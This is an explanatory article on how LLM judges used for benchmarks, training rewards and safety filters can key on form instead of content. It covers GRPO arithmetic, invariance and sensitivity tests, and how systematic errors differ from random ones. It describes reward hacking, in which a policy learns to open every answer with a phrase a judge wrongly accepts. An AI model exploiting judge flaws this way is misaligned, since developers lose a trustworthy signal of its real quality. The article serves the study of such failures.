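# LLM judges as reward signals and safety filters: what goes wrong when the verdict depends on form

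## What is an LLM judge, and what changes when its verdict trains or filters a model?

An LLM judge is a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, that gives a verdict or score on a piece of text, usually one written by another language model. Researchers use judges to score models on benchmarks, and developers now also use them to train models and filter text. The verdict should depend on one property of the text, such as whether an answer is correct or a message is harmful, but sometimes it also depends on surface features such as length, layout, tone or a stock opening phrase. The damage this does depends a great deal on how people use the verdict.

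### What goes in and what comes out

Every judge receives instructions and at least one response, and usually the prompt it answers. Some also receive a correct answer for comparison. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), a study of how training exploits judges, prints the instructions for a judge called xVerify. This judge receives a question, an output sentence and the correct answer, and writes "Correct" or "Incorrect". Other judges in the study return 0 or 1, and some of them aren't given the question.

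Many tasks have no single correct answer, and there a rubric often takes its place: a list of criteria, each with a weight. In the usual set-up, which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, describe, the judge receives the query $x$, the response $o$ and one criterion at a time, and returns a verdict $z_k$ of True or False. A formula then turns the verdicts into one number:

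$$r(x,o)=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,\mathbb{I}[z_k=\text{True}]}{\sum_k \max(w_k,0)}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the verdict is True and 0 otherwise. Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for advising emergency care, 3 points for naming the likely cause and −4 points for recommending a dangerous dose. A response that advises emergency care and recommends the dangerous dose, but doesn't name the likely cause, earns (5 − 4)/8 = 0.125.

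A judge can also compare two responses. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia's report on one of its open models, describes a judge that receives a conversation, a new user request and two responses. The judge writes out the strengths and weaknesses of both, scores each from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, and ranks the pair on a scale from 1 to 6.

### Prompted judges, trained verifiers and reward models

The simplest judge is an off-the-shelf model with a written prompt and no training for the task. A trained verifier is a model fine-tuned for one narrow job, typically deciding whether a response matches a known answer. Verifiers can be very small. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, xVerify, with about half a billion parameters, scored 0.985 on 1,000 responses, half right and half wrong, while a prompted general model with seven billion parameters scored 0.987.

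A reward model in the older sense outputs a single number $r$ for each response instead of a written verdict. Developers train it on pairs of responses, using people's judgments of which one they prefer. The standard training rule, the Bradley–Terry model, sets the probability that people prefer response A to response B at $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$. The model has no prompt in which developers can define what counts as good. It also gives a response the same score every time, so running it again adds nothing, as Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*. A judge that writes text can reach different verdicts on different runs, and developers can combine these by voting. When DeepSeek used six votes per item from its V3 model, the model's average on RewardBench, a test of agreement with known preferences, rose from 87.0 to 89.6, according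 to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

A generative reward model falls between a prompted judge and a scalar reward model. It is trained on preferences, but it writes out a judgment before giving its verdict. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) treats such models as a separate family. Nvidia's pairwise judge is one example, and in use it is an LLM judge with extra training. The terminology is not settled, though. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses "LLM-judge" for reward models too.

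### Why developers use them

A rule or a test suite can check the answers in much of mathematics and code, so no judge is needed there. Creative writing, medical advice and research reports can't be checked this way. The traditional substitute was a reward model trained on human comparisons, which are expensive. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it no longer uses scalar reward models. For tasks that are hard to verify, the model being trained also acts as the judge, guided by rubrics, and DeepSeek says this requires only a small set of human annotations.

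The other reason to use an LLM judge is scale. Nvidia's preference training for Nemotron 3 Nano used 128 prompts per step, with 16 responses each. Comparing every pair would take 120 judge calls per prompt, or 15,360 at every step. Human annotators could not keep up with that, and it was too much even for a machine, so Nvidia arranged the 16 responses in a circle and compared each only with its neighbours, which cut the calls to 16 per prompt. A few months later, in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), Nvidia went back to comparing all pairs to get a better signal.

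Other developers have used smaller judges to reduce the computation that grading requires. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) explains that grading one long research report against a full rubric takes dozens of calls to a large model, so the developers of a research agent trained a smaller rubric judge and made it their main source of reward. The online retailer Shopee trained a judge of about eight billion parameters for its CompassMax model. According to *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), when a reference answer exists, an output receives 1 if the judge rates it at least as good as the reference and 0 otherwise.

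### Measurement: the verdict goes into a table

HealthBench, a benchmark from OpenAI, shows the mildest use of a judge. It has 5,000 realistic health conversations, each with a rubric written by physicians, and the original grader is OpenAI's GPT-4.1. *MeditronFO* (2026), a paper on building medical language models, graded the open model gpt-oss-120b with a different judge, Google's Gemma-4-31B, and compared the results with OpenAI's published ones. At the low reasoning setting, the new scores were 6.9 points higher on the full benchmark, 11.6 points higher on its hard subset, and 6.4 points lower on a third subset. The paper attributes the gap to the grader. Because the scores shifted in different directions, no single correction removes the gap.

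At least one of the two graders made large errors, and anyone who ranked models by mixing their scores would get the ranking wrong. But the errors did not change gpt-oss-120b itself, and the remedy was easy, since the paper compares models only under one grader. In an even plainer failure, *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, has a dash in a table because a program could not parse the judge's output for one competing model.

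Judges make two kinds of error. A false accept is rewarding or letting through something the judge should reject, and a false reject is refusing something it should accept. Papers on answer checkers call a false accept a false positive, while papers on harm detectors call it a false negative, because there "positive" means harmful. When verdicts are averaged to measure a model, the two kinds of error can partly cancel.

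### Training: the verdict becomes a reward

*Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) uses the same HealthBench rubrics and the same judge, GPT-4.1, to train a model. The judge's task is the same, but its output is now a reward, the number that training pushes a model to increase. The model being trained is called the policy.

A common method for this is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. One update on one prompt, with eight sampled answers, goes like this:

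1. The policy writes eight different answers to the prompt.
2. The judge scores each of them. With a true/false judge this gives eight rewards $r_1,\dots,r_8$, each 0 or 1.
3. The training program computes an advantage for each answer, its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation: $A_i=(r_i-\text{mean}(r))/\text{std}(r)$.
4. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in answer $i$ receives the same advantage $A_i$. The program adjusts the policy so that tokens with a positive advantage become more probable and tokens with a negative one less probable.
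5. A clipping rule limits the adjustment. In the experiments of Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale, an answer gains nothing further once a token's probability has grown by 30 percent, or shrunk by 20 percent if the advantage is negative.

The program then moves on to other prompts, and the changed policy writes the next answers.

Suppose two of the eight answers are correct, and the judge also accepts one of the six wrong ones, perhaps because that answer opens with a confident phrase. The mean reward is then 3/8 instead of 2/8, and the advantages shift as follows.

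| Answers | Advantage with no judging error | Advantage with one false accept |
|---|---|---|
| The two correct ones | +1.73 | +1.29 |
| The wrong one that the judge accepts | −0.58 | +1.29 |
| The five other wrong ones | −0.58 | −0.77 |

The update pushes the policy towards the wrong answer exactly as strongly as towards the correct ones. It applies to every token, so it also makes the policy slightly more likely to open with the confident phrase next time.

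The problem is worse on harder prompts. If all eight answers are wrong and the judge rejects them all, every reward equals the mean and the policy learns nothing from the group. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that GRPO updates in general come from the spread of rewards within a group, however many of the answers were wrong. If the judge wrongly accepts one of the eight, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and alone sets the direction of the update. If the judge instead rejects the only correct answer in a group, all the rewards are zero, so the policy loses a useful training signal but isn't trained toward a wrong answer.

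The dependence on spread also explains why a more accurate judge can train a worse policy. Zhang and colleagues compared true/false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10, using eight answers per query. When the judge was the open model GPT-OSS-20B, ratings agreed with the reference labels less often than verdicts did in all four settings tested, yet they produced the better policy in seven of eight comparisons. Ratings leave fewer ties, and tied scores provide no training signal. The differences between the policies were mostly small, so this evidence is suggestive at best. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) likewise found that the most accurate judge on a fixed test need not be the best one to train against.

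This kind of reward is a measurable proxy for a goal that nobody can measure directly. Reward hacking means raising the reward without achieving that goal. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) define it slightly more narrowly in their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, as training that shifts probability towards outputs that score high on the proxy while the true objective gets worse. Neither definition requires the policy to intend anything, since the arithmetic in the table is enough to produce reward hacking.

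The original GRPO method penalizes the policy for moving away from its starting point. It measures this movement as the KL divergence between the policy's current and starting output distributions, and subtracts a small multiple of it from the objective. DeepSeekMath set the multiplier at 0.04. Liu and colleagues at Meta and Yale set it to zero by default because they saw no better performance with the penalty. In a run like theirs, clipping still limits each update, but no term in the objective keeps the policy close to its starting point.

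### Filtering: the verdict decides what gets through

A judge can also select texts without changing the weights of the model that wrote them. In a safety filter, the judge checks a model's outputs before they reach users and blocks those it classifies as harmful. In best-of-n selection, a model writes $n$ answers to one prompt, the judge scores them, and the user receives only the highest-scoring one. Zhang and colleagues found that best-of-n selection improved answers to medical and scientific questions. Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Nano to pick the best of several candidate solutions itself.

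Best-of-n sampling selects the answer the judge scores highest, even when that score is undeserved. Suppose 5 percent of a model's answers have a feature that makes the judge wrongly score them above all the others. A user who receives one random answer will see the feature 5 percent of the time. With 16 candidates, the chance that at least one has it is $1-0.95^{16}$, or about 56 percent, and the judge will pick such an answer whenever there is one. More than half of the answers users receive are then selected because of a judging error, even though neither the model nor the judge has changed.

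The uses of a judge differ mainly in what an error affects. When a judge is used for measurement, an error makes a score wrong, but someone can recompute it with a better grader. In training, an error helps determine what the model becomes, and in filtering, it affects what gets through.

When an LLM judge filters training data, its verdicts also shape what the model learns. When Nvidia built the science questions for Nemotron 3 Nano, it used an LLM judge to check every generated variant for correct format, preservation of the question's original intent, and consistent reasoning. The variants that passed became training examples. This kind of supervised training raises the probability of every text in the set, so the model also learns to imitate variants the judge wrongly accepted. Wrong rejections are harder to notice because the rejected text is missing from the data that anyone would later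 inspect.

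## How can one test whether a judge reads content or form?

To test whether a judge relies on form, one can change only the form of a text and check that the verdict stays the same, then change only the content that matters and check that the verdict changes. This is more informative than measuring how often the judge is right, which will not uncover a reliance on form. If the correct answers in a test set also happen to be the tidy ones, a judge that rewards tidiness will do well on it.

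### Reliability and validity

Measurement theory, from the social sciences, distinguishes reliability from validity. An instrument is reliable if it gives the same reading again under the same conditions, and valid if the reading reflects what it should measure. A bathroom scale stuck at 70 kilograms is reliable but not valid. What an LLM judge should measure is called the construct, such as correctness or harmfulness. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argued in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that developers had adopted LLM judges faster than anyone had examined their reliability or validity.

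A judge can give consistent verdicts across repeated runs and still strongly favor responses in a particular position. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges. For 16 of the judges, they measured how well repeated runs agreed and how much the order of two responses affected the choice. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, had the highest repeat score, 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, but it chose the response in one particular position about 69 percent of the time. The researchers showed every pair in both orders, so a judge with no position preference would have chosen each position 50 percent of the time. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had a repeat score almost as high and chose one position 62.5 percent of the time.

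High repeat scores are also easy to get. Norman and colleagues ran every judge at temperature 0, which makes a model pick its most probable output each time. A judge that prefers the first response for no good reason will therefore keep preferring it when the test is repeated.

### The two conditions

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, turn validity into something a tester can count. Write $J(x)$ for the judge's verdict on a text $x$, and $Tx$ for the text after an edit $T$. An edit preserves the construct if the correct verdict is the same before and after it, and changes the construct if the correct verdict differs. A valid judge gives $J(x)=J(Tx)$ after every edit that preserves the construct and $J(x)\neq J(Tx)$ after every edit that changes it. Since no real judge manages this every time, Chen and colleagues measure how often it happens:

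$$S=\Pr[J(x)=J(Tx)\mid T\text{ preserves the construct}]$$

$$R=\Pr[J(x)\neq J(Tx)\mid T\text{ changes the construct}]$$

$S$ is the judge's invariance and $R$ its sensitivity. Whether an edit preserves the construct depends on the judge's task. For example, making a text more formal should not affect a verdict on its accuracy, but may well affect one on its tone. The size of the edit does not determine this, because replacing "some" with "all" can make a true claim false, while a complete rewrite can leave it true.

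High and low values of $S$ and $R$ give four kinds of judge.

| | $R$ high | $R$ low |
|---|---|---|
| $S$ high | Valid | Insensitive: the verdict is steady but misses changes that matter |
| $S$ low | Unstable: the verdict may change after any edit at all | Invalid: the verdict changes with form and not with content |

### A judge that looks for bullet points

Suppose a judge is meant to check whether short answers about drug doses are correct, but it accepts any answer that contains a bulleted list and rejects the rest. The test set has five correct answers and five wrong ones. All five correct answers and one wrong one use a list. The judge's verdicts match the labels on nine of the ten answers, which looks like a good result.

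The tester then edits each answer twice. The first edit changes only the form. The tester rewords seven answers without changing their layout, and in the other three turns a list into prose or prose into a list. The second edit changes one number, so that a correct dose becomes wrong or a wrong dose becomes correct.

| Edit | Answers | Verdict stays | Verdict changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New wording, same layout | 7 | 7 | 0 |
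| List to prose, or prose to list | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| One number changed | 10 | 10 | 0 |

This gives $S=7/10=0.7$ and $R=0/10=0$. The value of $R$ alone shows that the judge is not reading content. $S$ depends entirely on which form edits the tester chose. It would have been 1 with new wording alone and 0 with layout changes alone. Chen and colleagues therefore insist that anyone who reports a profile must name the edits behind it. No list of edits covers every form that a trained policy might produce, which also makes it hard to test whether a repair has worked.

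### Why one score is not enough

Chen and colleagues give an elementary proof that $S$ and $R$ are independent, meaning that one can construct a judge with any pair of values between 0 and 1. Therefore, no amount of testing for invariance can limit how insensitive a judge might be.

Combining $S$ and $R$ into one score can produce misleading rankings. A judge that accepts everything without reading it has $S=1$ and $R=0$. If $S$ carries 80 percent of the weight in an average, this judge scores 0.80, while one with $S=0.75$ and $R=0.90$ scores 0.78. With equal weights, the judge that accepts everything scores 0.5, as does one that changes its verdict after every edit. A harmonic mean, which is low whenever either value is near zero, gives both of them 0. But a judge that tosses a coin each time has $S=R=0.5$ and a harmonic mean of 0.5, while the average profile that Chen and colleagues measured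 on real judges gets 0.48.

Their conclusion that no single number can tell a valid judge from a broken one goes slightly too far. A judge that ignores the text always has $S+R=1$, whether its verdict is constant or random, so requiring the average of $S$ and $R$ to be clearly above 0.5 would exclude it. The average would still not show which kind of error a judge makes. Profiles of (0.9, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.9) have the same average, but the first judge misses most changes in content and the second reacts to most changes in form.

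Cut-offs also complicate comparisons between judges. Many judges give a grade, which a cut-off turns into a verdict. Moving the cut-off can raise $R$ but lower $S$, so a judge can show a higher $R$ than another judge at its usual cut-off even though it is worse at every level of $S$. Chen and colleagues avoid this by asking each judge for a grade, setting the cut-off themselves, and comparing all the judges at points where $S$ is at least 0.90.

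### The measured profile

The construct in their experiment is whether a scientific sentence claims more than its evidence supports. For the sentence "The drug may reduce pain in adults with arthritis," one group of content edits widens the claim, for instance to all adults. The other group keeps the scope but makes the claim more certain, for instance by deleting "may". The form edits change the layout, the level of formality or the order of clauses.

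Across seven judges and four domains, $S$ averaged 0.945 and $R$ averaged 0.319. The judges missed about two-thirds of the edits that made a sentence overclaim.

| Judge | $S$ | $R$ | $R$, wider claims | $R$, firmer claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.917 | 0.561 | 0.629 | 0.500 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 0.906 | 0.447 | 0.474 | 0.423 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.968 | 0.408 | 0.474 | 0.349 |
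| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.958 | 0.309 | 0.405 | 0.223 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.906 | 0.245 | 0.362 | 0.140 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.979 | 0.168 | 0.239 | 0.107 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.979 | 0.093 | 0.095 | 0.092 |

These judges do respond to content. On average, content edits changed their verdicts 31.9 percent of the time, compared with 5.5 percent for form edits. Their main weakness is failing to change the verdict when they should, and all of them were worse at catching edits that made a claim more certain than edits that made it broader. Deleting a hedge such as "may" changed the verdict only 21 percent of the time, compared with 44.5 percent for strengthening a quantifier. Deleted hedges may be harder to catch because the edited text contains no new word to detect. But adding an intensifier changed the verdict only 23.5 percent of the time, so that can't be the whole explanation.

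Three annotators independently labelled 478 pairs of sentences, without knowing which sentence had been edited or what the edit was meant to do. They marked which sentence, if either, claimed more than the evidence allowed, and any two of them agreed about 85 percent of the time. Based on these labels, Chen and colleagues kept 246 of the 288 content edits and 96 of the 190 form edits.

The paper contains good evidence against using a language model to decide whether an edit overclaims, although one would have been cheaper. The model that checked the edits for other faults also recorded whether each edited sentence claimed more than the original. It recorded this for 24.1 percent of the wider claims and 8.8 percent of the firmer ones. An early version of the procedure kept only edits that this model recognised as overclaiming, and the model rejected all 12 of the firmer claims that reached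 it. A test built that way contains only changes that models can already detect, so every judge will look more sensitive than it is.

The figure of 0.319 concerns one subtle construct, so the same judges might do much better at spotting a wrong number. Most of the seven are small or inexpensive models, well behind the strongest available in late 2026. The figure for $S$ rests on 96 edits of three kinds, none of which changes the length of a text, and a wider range of edits could only reveal more failures. Claude Haiku 4.5, the most sensitive judge, gave the same sentence the same grade only 41 percent of the time when asked again. That noise can't account for much of its sensitivity, since its verdicts after the cut-off changed on only 8.3 percent of form edits. The paper's abstract reports that wider and firmer claims respond in opposite ways when a writer model is told to be accurate, but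 the body states that this experiment was not run.

### Measuring the judge's own noise

A changed verdict after an edit doesn't prove that the edit caused the change, because many judges sometimes change their verdict on identical input. A practical test therefore goes roughly like this:

1. The tester writes down exactly what the judge should assess, because this settles which edits count as form and which as content.
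2. Each text gets at least one edit of each kind, and someone checks the edits.
3. The judge grades the unedited texts several times. The share of verdicts that change is the noise floor.
4. The judge grades the edited texts, and the tester compares each verdict with the judge's own verdict on the original.
5. The tester reports how often verdicts changed after each kind of edit, next to the noise floor.

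*MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) introduces a tool that automates this. In one experiment, Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, compared pairs of answers to search questions. It changed its verdict in 14 to 16 percent of cases after edits that should have made no difference. Repeating the runs would not have revealed this problem, because the verdict changed at most 0.4 percent of the time on identical input.

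They also tested content edits on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, where the judge had to decide whether an answer and its reasoning were correct. The ranges below reflect edits written by two models. All figures are percentages.

| Judge | Accuracy | Changed on identical input | Changed after form edits | Errors detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.0–96.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 41.1–54.9 |
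| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98.0–98.4 | 0.3 | 0.3–0.6 | 48.6–67.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 90.4–90.8 | 0.4–0.7 | 3.6–3.9 | 9.2–10.0 |

This matches the pattern that Chen and colleagues found, although the construct is very different and one judge is much newer. Gemma 3 4B was right about nine answers in ten but caught only about one in ten of the errors that the edits introduced. However, the detection rates are less reliable than they look. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rate rose by 19 points when a different model wrote the edits, and no people checked the edits, so some of the missed "errors" may not have been errors.

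Subtracting the noise floor seems the obvious correction, but it can mislead. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested 25 judges by rewording the instruction given to the judge, leaving the judged text alone. They gave each judge the same instruction twice and a reworded version as well, and computed

$$\Delta = (\text{agreement across wordings}) - (\text{agreement with itself on identical input})$$

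On a task that asked for a coherence rating from 1 to 5, Llama 3 8B gave the same rating every time on identical input and 66.8 percent of the time across wordings, so $\Delta$ was −33 points. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the figures were 67.0 and 61.6 percent, so $\Delta$ was −5 points. DeepSeek's drop was smaller only because its ratings already differed on a third of the items when the input was identical, which left little agreement for a change in wording to reduce. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion from any result where a judge's agreement on identical input is below 90 percent. In a pilot run that they discarded, one wrong setting had made a judge noisy enough to hide the whole effect.

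*When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) ran its local models so that the same input always produced the same output, so any change in their verdicts came from the edit to the input. Adding light surface noise, such as social media fillers, changed about 12 percent of a Llama judge's verdicts and about 2 percent of a GPT judge's. Newer and larger judges generally changed fewer of their verdicts.

In a graded version of the content test, the tester damages the input more and more and checks whether the judge's performance falls. *Noise-Response Calibration* (2026) did this with tables of data and found no significant fall on most of the tasks. A judge that does equally well on corrupted data probably wasn't using the data much.

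### Automated test suites

Writing and checking edits by hand is slow, so two recent systems generate them automatically. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source library from the RAND Corporation. The library adds blank lines, spaces or indentation to responses, paraphrases them, and makes them longer or shorter. For the content test, it rewrites a response so that the correct verdict reverses. (This test measured judges' sensitivity on a small scale some months before Chen and colleagues, who write that, to their knowledge, nobody had done so before them.) Dev and colleagues ran four judges on benchmarks that included harmful requests and school essays, and no judge was reliable on every benchmark.

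The numbers don't support their most striking conclusion well, which is that changes in layout hurt judges more than paraphrases do. The library scores a judge by whether its verdict matches the expected label, not its own earlier verdict, so a judge that was wrong from the start fails the layout test even if the layout has no effect on it. Scores after layout changes should therefore be compared with scores on unchanged duplicates. On the essays, judges matched the expected grade 37.5 percent of the time on duplicates and between 35 and 52.5 percent of the time after layout changes, so layout had no visible effect. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the scores were 68 percent on duplicates and 50 to 62 percent after layout changes. That may be a real drop, but each test used only about ten texts, so a single text can move a judge's score by around ten points.

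The results are more worrying, though equally rough, for edits that should reverse the verdict. On average, the judges gave the correct new verdict 63 percent of the time on HarmBench and 50 percent on FORTRESS, a benchmark about national security and public safety. Larger audits of safety judges use the same kind of paired edits.

Another weakness of a fixed menu of edits is that the same edit can be harmless for one judge and relevant for another. Adding detail, for example, should lower a score for concision but may raise one for coverage. In *SANE*, Ludwick and Hsiao (2026) have an AI agent read a judge's description and design tests for that judge. For a toxicity judge, the agent took a neutral report about a neighbourhood programme and added a sentence that belittled the residents' association without swear words. The toxicity score should not fall after this edit.

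Ludwick and Hsiao compared their system with the RAND library on judges of five qualities, including faithfulness to a source, fluency and toxicity. Their system produced 77 usable groups of tests, of which 31 exposed a fault, while the library produced 21, of which 10 did. They also ranked 11 models by how many faithfulness tests each passed, and compared this with how well the same models' scores matched human labels on a separate benchmark. The rank correlation was 0.85 for their tests and 0.10 for the library's. This is the best evidence so far that such tests reflect a judge's quality, although it covers only faithfulness. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the RAND library, which allows for human review of its edits, because both systems ran without any.

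### Why agreement with human labels can mislead

Most developers validate a judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), a study of judge reliability, defines the validity of a judgment by measures of this agreement. But high agreement can mislead for two reasons.

The simpler one is luck. When a judge chooses between two responses, guessing alone gives 50 percent agreement. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

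$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the judge and the labels agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Norman and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B agreed with the labels on 66.4 percent of the items in JudgeBench, a set of response pairs labelled for correctness. With $p_e$ near 0.5, that is a kappa of only about 0.3. A judge's performance on one benchmark can also be a poor guide to its performance on another. By kappa, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench, which records people's preferences, but twentieth on JudgeBench.

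The paper's main finding is that raw agreement on MT-Bench exceeds kappa by 34 to 41 points for every judge. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had 84.9 percent agreement and a kappa of 0.511. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement ($p_e$), which they put at around one third because a verdict can be A, B or a tie. But with that value, the formula gives Gemini a kappa of about 0.77, so most of the gap must have another source. That source is probably ties, since the agreement figure leaves out every comparison that people called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them. The advice to report kappa still holds.

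Norman and colleagues recommend that anyone deploying a judge first report kappa, swap the order of responses, run the judge at least three times, and use two benchmarks. These checks are worthwhile and take little effort. But none of them involves editing the content of a response, so a judge with very low sensitivity to content could pass them all if the benchmarks don't expose the problem.

A judge that reads only form may well beat chance on a benchmark, because the labels can follow form. Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors that never see the question or any evidence. One uses only the length of a response, another counts things like punctuation, digits and hedging words, and a third uses short sequences of characters. Given two responses, the best of these predictors picked the preferred one in 54.7 percent of pairs in RM-Bench, 62.4 percent in RewardBench and 67.4 percent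 in MT-Bench, where guessing gives 50 percent. According to Chen and colleagues, RewardBench tried to control for length by keeping preferred responses no longer than rejected ones. As a result, always choosing the shorter response is right 59.7 percent of the time on that benchmark.

These crude features predict the labels in the public benchmarks moderately well. Judges agree with the MT-Bench votes about 80 to 85 percent of the time, so they must be using something beyond these features, but agreement of 67 percent would be no evidence that a judge reads the content. The extreme case is a dataset that some of the same researchers had built earlier, in which each label recorded how a text was generated. The simple predictors got 99.6 percent of its pairs right, so a judge's agreement with those labels is no evidence that it reads the content either. Labels are hardest to predict from form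 in RM-Bench, because its makers wrote every response in three styles.

It is less clear what the MT-Bench result means. People may simply prefer longer answers, or longer answers may really be better. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that annotators chose the longer response in roughly 70 percent of usable MT-Bench comparisons. Norman and colleagues also found that the verdicts of all 21 judges had almost no correlation with length (below 0.011). This seems odd, because judges that agree so often with voters who favour length should show some preference for it themselves. Norman and colleagues warn that they used only one prompt and one measure of length, so the near-zero figure is probably not a safe basis for ignoring length.

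### What if the edit changes the meaning?

In all of these tests, an edit meant to change only the form may also change the meaning, in which case the judge is right to change its verdict. This happens often. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, applied similar edits to older models on ordinary language tasks such as answering questions. They checked 967 apparent failures by hand and found that 62 percent were real. Faulty edits were the most common cause of the false alarms. In one, a deliberate misspelling turned "capital" into "apitpul", which a reader would be unlikely to decode.

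Rerunning a failed test doesn't filter out false alarms caused by faulty edits, because each run uses the same faulty edit. When Cho and colleagues reran each failed test until it had run ten times, 46 percent of these false alarms recurred in every run, compared with 21 percent of the real faults.

Chen and colleagues had the same problem when they tried to lengthen sentences without changing their meaning. The model that wrote the edits kept adding phrases like "as is well known", which make a claim that isn't in the evidence. In a first batch of 46 edits, 67.4 percent changed how much was claimed, according to a majority of annotators. Rewriting the instructions three times didn't help. A program that rejected any edit containing a phrase from a fixed list brought the figure down to 10.9 percent. Even then, the annotators could not agree on whether naming something more precisely changes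 a claim, so Chen and colleagues dropped both kinds of length edit. Their figure for $S$ therefore doesn't cover length.

Swapping the order of two responses can't change what either one says, and adding blank lines rarely does, but someone has to check every other kind of edit. In the RAND project, reviewers accepted all the edits to single responses but had to correct 14 of the 16 agent transcripts in which the library had tried to insert a violation. Ludwick and Hsiao use a panel of model runs to check that a test suits the judge, that the edit does what it should, and that the expected result applies to the particular text. Only 57 percent of their generated cases and 61 percent of those from the RAND library passed all three checks. Such a panel is fast, but it may share the judges' weaknesses, as the model that rejected all 12 firmer claims did.

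Bad edits lower both measures for a good judge. If a form edit accidentally changes the meaning, a good judge changes its verdict and its $S$ falls. If a content edit accidentally leaves the meaning unchanged, a good judge keeps its verdict and its $R$ falls. A high $S$ is therefore fairly safe from the objection that the edits were bad, but a low $R$ is only as trustworthy as the people or models who checked them. This makes the 0.319 from Chen and colleagues more credible, because three people checked every pair, and is a reason for caution about detection rates that depend only on a model's judgment of the edits.

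## Why is an error tied to form worse than a random error?

Suppose two judges check answers to math problems, and both accept every correct answer. Judge A accepts any wrong answer with probability 0.10, whatever the answer looks like. Judge B accepts every wrong answer that begins with a certain phrase and rejects the rest. In the test set, 10 percent of the wrong answers begin with that phrase. Both judges therefore have a false accept rate of 10 percent on the test, so a developer has no reason to prefer either one based on that result.

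Training makes the two judges' error rates diverge. Suppose a policy never solves the task. Under Judge A, its average reward is 0.10 and can't improve, because every wrong answer has the same chance of being accepted. Under Judge B, its average reward may also start at 0.10, but answers with the phrase get 1 and the rest get 0. Each update makes the phrase more common, until the policy opens every answer with it and its average reward reaches 1.00.

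### Random, systematic and exploitable errors

Judge A's errors are random and Judge B's are systematic. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines a random error as one whose chance depends only on whether the answer is right. The chance of a systematic error also depends on something else, such as a keyword, a format or the question. A policy can learn to produce or avoid systematic errors, but it can change its chance of a random error only by changing whether its answer is right.

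*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty reward checkers, calls a systematic false accept exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. Whether an error is exploitable therefore depends on the policy as well as the judge. For example, Judge B's error would have no effect on a policy that never wrote the phrase.

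### How much signal survives random errors

Write $\rho^+$ for the false accept rate and $\rho^-$ for the false reject rate. Let $r^*$ be the reward an answer deserves, 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A wrong answer earns a reward with probability $\rho^+$ and a correct one with probability $1-\rho^-$, so the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[r\mid r^*]=\rho^+ + J\,r^*,\qquad J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

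GRPO then subtracts the group mean, which on average is $\rho^+ + J\,\overline{r^*}$. This leaves

$$J\,(r^*-\overline{r^*})$$

The term $\rho^+$ has dropped out, and random errors have multiplied the learning signal by $J$. Judge A has $J=0.9$, so it costs the policy a tenth of the signal. (GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which changes the size of the signal but not its sign.)

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out what follows for training. If the policy answers a prompt wrongly with probability $p$, and $p$ is neither 0 nor 1, then in their simplest model

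$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ the standard deviation of the rewards. Only $J$ can change the sign. When $J$ is positive, wrong answers die out, more slowly if $J$ is small. At zero, right and wrong answers earn the same on average and training has no direction. Below zero, wrong answers earn more and the policy gets worse.

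The test used Python problems and Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model that solved about 12.8 percent of the problems before training. Each figure is an average of five runs.

| $J$ | False accepts | False rejects | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

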